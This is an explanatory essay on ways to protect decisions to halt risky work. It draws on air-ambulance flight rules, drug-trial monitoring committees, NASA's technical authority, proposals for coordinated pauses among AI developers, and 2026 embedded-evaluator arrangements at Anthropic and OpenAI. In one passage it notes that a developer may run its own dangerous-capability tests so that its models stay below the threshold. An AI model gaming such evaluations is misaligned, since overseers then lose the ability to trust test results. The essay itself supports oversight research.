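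Calling for a slowdown carries some political risk, which makes the statements a little more informative. CBS News reported that Trump had called fears about AI endangering humanity a "hoax", and that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had dismissed "doomsday narratives". An executive who publicly disagrees with them may annoy a president and an important supplier, but may also please recruits, voters and his own staff.

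The companies have acted both less and more cautiously than their statements suggested. OpenAI and Anthropic both released powerful new models in September while calling for a slower pace. The petition said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone, but a few months later Anthropic postponed its training alone. Its delay partly meets the condition that other executives had set. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails on the day of his essay. A matching delay would have been much stronger evidence that OpenAI meant what it had said.

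## Ways to shield or bind the decision

Keeping a promise to pause takes willpower. People in other dangerous work have tried to rely on willpower less by hiding information from the person deciding, fixing the decision in advance or giving it to somebody else. The effects of these remedies can show whether pressure was changing decisions. If helicopter pilots turned down more flights once nobody told them about the patient, knowing about the patient must have been affecting their judgement. A remedy's popularity is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that people expected the pressure to matter.

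### Pilots who don't know the patient

An air-ambulance pilot may have to decide at night whether the weather is good enough to fetch a dying patient. In 2006 the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, listed the pressure to fly quickly in all conditions among the reasons this work is inherently dangerous.

Many services therefore don't tell the pilot how ill the patient is until the pilot has accepted or refused the flight. StatPearls, a medical reference work, calls this an accepted best practice. The head of the industry's association said, in a description published by Flight Safety Foundation, that the pilot is told only the location, and that even the medical team doesn't learn the patient's condition until the pilot has decided.

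This has a drawback, because the patient's condition ought to affect how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a crash would kill four people. If flying raises the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, the flight saves lives on average as long as the chance of a crash is below about 2.5%. If it raises that chance by only one point, the limit is about 0.25%. A pilot who doesn't know which patient is waiting has to apply the same limit to both.

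A pilot can feel sorry for an injured child with nobody watching, so even a large effect from blinding pilots to patient details would show that sympathy distorts decisions, not that visibility does. The effect is also hard to measure. The NTSB noted in 2009 that operators did not have to report how much they flew, so it could count accidents but not calculate accident rates. If accidents fell from twelve a year to eight after services adopted blinding, the pilots might have become more careful or just flown a third less.

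Blinding also stops working once the patient is on board. In March 2016 a pilot in Alabama collected a road-accident victim at night, in fog and light rain. According to the NTSB, the nearest weather station reported cloud at 300 feet. The helicopter crashed 90 seconds after takeoff, killing all four people in it. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the investigators cited poor oversight by the operator's control centre and the pilot's "self-induced pressure to complete the mission", which can arise even when nobody is watching.

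Fixed rules cover this stage better. The NTSB had asked for a rule requiring pilots to consult someone else when a flight's risk reaches a preset level. The FAA's *Helicopter Air Ambulance, Commercial Helicopter, and Part 91 Helicopter Operations* (2014) cites a 2012 law that makes air ambulances follow commercial operators' weather limits whenever medical staff are on board.

StatPearls describes another common rule, "3 to go, 1 to say no", under which any crew member can cancel a flight without having to explain. This should remove much of the stopping penalty within the crew, but crews will also cancel some safe flights. In the earlier example of two reviewers with a veto, adding a third would cut the share of unsafe launches that get through from 1% to 0.1% and raise the share of safe launches blocked from 19% to 27%.

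Cancelled flights can hurt patients. *Treatment, transport, and primary care involvement*, a study of two Norwegian helicopter services, examined 172 missions that did not go ahead and that no neighbouring service completed. Weather stopped nearly 90% of them, and 73% were for acute cases. The patients who still needed to travel went by road or boat.

Pilots need to know when others have refused to fly. ENA (2025), the American association of emergency nurses, mentions websites such as weatherturndown.com, where pilots can check for refusals before they accept a flight. A service can then treat another's refusal as a warning, not only as a chance to win business.

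### Committees that see results early

In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians examines the results while the trial is running. Its members can compare patients on the new drug with the other patients, but the company that pays for the trial and the doctors who treat the patients usually can't. The committee advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial.

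Before the trial starts, the statisticians normally set a stopping boundary, the amount of evidence that would justify ending it early. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the committee meets after 20 deaths and again after 40. If the drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. If the drug doubles the death rate, about two in three deaths will be among patients taking it.

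| Deaths so far | Stop if at least this many were on the drug | Chance of having stopped by then if the drug is harmless | Chance of having stopped by then if it doubles the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 15% |
| 40 | 28 | 1.2% | 42% |

This boundary seldom stops a harmless drug, but it misses the dangerous one more than half the time. The committee could instead stop at 14 deaths out of the first 20. That would catch the dangerous drug 48% of the time at the first meeting, but it would also stop a harmless one 5.8% of the time. People have to choose between these errors with or without a written boundary, but writing one down makes them choose before they know which result they would prefer.

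A boundary also guards against the false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly. If a committee checks the growing data five times, and each check on its own has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Committees usually treat the boundary as a guide, because a rare side effect or news from another trial may matter more than the number of deaths.

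Secrecy protects the trial as well as the people judging it. Doctors who knew that the new drug was slightly ahead might refuse to give patients the old one, and the trial would never produce a clear answer. So even a good comparison of trials with and without a committee would not isolate the effect of an audience. Until the trial is over, patients have to trust a few people they will never meet, and other scientists can't point out a mistake.

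### Rules that managers write for themselves

Managers can also set their own stopping rules. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave senior executives a failing product launch, found that they strongly tended to continue it, and tested five ways of reducing that tendency. Giving the executives better information had little effect, as did asking them at the time of the launch to commit to their own stopping rule.

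This is discouraging for safety frameworks, which are largely rules that developers set for themselves. An executive who wrote a rule knows what she meant by it and can usually find a reason why this case is different. The crosswind limit that stopped Challenger's launch on 27 January was harder to argue with, because the launch team had not invented it for that flight. The experiments don't show whether public embarrassment would have made the executives keep their rules. Karnofsky thinks it helped Anthropic keep at least one of its own rules.

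More reviews may not help either. Long (2018), in *For Project Managers, Fewer Reviews Might Yield Timelier Decisions*, describes an online game in which participants managed a multi-stage project and could abandon it along the way. Those who reviewed the project more often took longer to give it up. Participants were more likely to quit after seeing its value fall, and they quit most often midway through the project. Long concludes that managers might do well to limit reviews.

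That advice is risky for a safety programme, because a review is often how people find the fault. Suppose a fault appears at a random time. If a manager holds monthly reviews and stops only after the third bad one, the faulty project will run for two and a half months on average. If she holds quarterly reviews and stops at the first bad one, it will run for a month and a half. If she holds monthly reviews and stops at the first bad one, it will run for only two weeks. A company could keep the frequent tests and make the decision less often, provided that a very alarming result can force an early meeting.

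### Giving the decision to somebody else

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended moving some decisions from the managers responsible for the schedule to an independent technical authority. This group of engineers, with its own budget, would set the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every request to waive them. Before Challenger, the head of the booster project could waive his own project's restriction on launching.

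NASA adopted a version of the idea, and it was soon tested. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted "no-go" on the next shuttle flight because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The crew could wait at the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight went well. The objection had at least reached the top of the agency, unlike Thiokol's. But Griffin also had to answer to Congress for finishing the station on time, so the independence of the officials below him had not removed the pressure. Technical authority also did not stop engineers on the Starliner programme from feeling that they had to prove the capsule was unsafe.

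Confidential reporting can help bad news reach decision-makers, but it doesn't shield the decision itself. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees can tell their company and the regulator about mistakes, generally without punishment if the mistake was honest. FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions* reports more than 1,300 participants and says air-ambulance services can join too. NASA runs a separate system and removes names before sharing reports.

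Wide use of confidential reporting suggests that fear of exposure was keeping people quiet, though a convenient form and a promise that someone will read it would also produce more reports. The regulator can't judge how dangerous flying is from the number of reports, because a doubling could mean that pilots are making twice as many mistakes or that they are reporting a larger share of them. The public also learns about hazards but not which airlines had them, so passengers can't put pressure on the worst airline.

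### Pausing together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme that would bind several AI developers at once. If a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same. They resume only once someone has analysed the danger and the models pass a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett think might need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

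| Version | Who enforces the pause | How rivals learn of the failure | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | The developer publishes its results | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developer tells them | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests all their models | The auditor tells them | The auditor |
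| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator tells them | The regulator |

The voluntary version relies on public pressure to make developers stop, and Alaga and Schuett like it least. They expect money and prestige to outweigh that pressure when the stakes are high, and think developers may avoid publishing results that could embarrass them. A developer that runs its own tests can also, deliberately or not, run them in a way that keeps its models below the threshold. The silence about several of the 2026 pauses supports part of this worry, since the public can't press for a pause over something it hasn't heard about.

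Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising. In the race models, a company has less to lose by stopping if its rivals find out quickly and believe it, and an auditor could give them credible news without telling the public. Each company also loses less ground in a shared pause than by stopping alone. But false alarms would stop work more often, because one developer's mistaken test failure would pause all of them. If each of four developers independently had a 5% chance a year of failing a test by mistake, a developer pausing alone would stop needlessly in 5% of years, while under the scheme all four would stop in about 19%. With several auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett also warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work may break antitrust law.

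### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation able to act as a mutual auditor, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has agreed to let it order a pause.

In September 2026, the two companies promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work on the premises with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that they are needed because outsiders used to test a model shortly before release, which was too late to catch something like the Hugging Face breach, where the problem arose much earlier in development.

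Anthropic began with the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other large commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

On 15 October Anthropic gave METR much wider access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of freedom for evaluators. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation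 SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced a similar programme a month later with four organisations. METR is to examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fourth arrangement, which is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

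| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records for agreed questions |
| Talking to employees | As with a colleague, apart from a few excluded subjects | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before a substantive talk with anyone else |
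| Publishing | No approval needed; Anthropic can remove information in narrow, preset categories | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Saying what was withheld | Can say whether the removals were justified | Can explain how removals limit its conclusions |

Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of what Altman promised.

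In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs another safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The company had fired three safety employees, one of whom had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. The three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

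OpenAI also has a legal reason to be careful. California sued it the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, and anything an assessor publishes could become evidence. Fear of lawsuits was one reason TEPCO did not add precautions at Fukushima.

### What outsiders can still correct

Suppose that when teams ought to stop a project, they wrongly continue 30% of the time in public and 20% of the time in private. If outsiders catch 50% of the public mistakes in time but only 10% of the private ones, 15% of the public projects and 18% of the private ones continue by mistake, so privacy does more harm than good. If outsiders catch only 25% of the public mistakes, 22.5% of the public projects continue by mistake, and privacy is better. An evaluator who could catch 30% of the private mistakes would reduce the private rate to 14%, lower than any of the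 rates above.

These numbers are invented, and the last one depends on whether evaluators can change anything. METR has shown that they can at least find a weak argument. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR had seen nonpublic material and still concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though that doesn't mean the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But the report dated from February and the review appeared in May, so the correction was to the published reasoning and came months later.

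An evaluation that must be finished before a company trains or releases a model could do more. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions. Unlike the regulator at Davis-Besse, embedded evaluators can't order a shutdown, and companies can end the arrangements when the current agreements expire. Illinois is due to introduce audits of AI developers in 2028. If the state rather than the developer decides what the auditors examine, a company will no longer be able to keep them away from the questions it least wants to answer.
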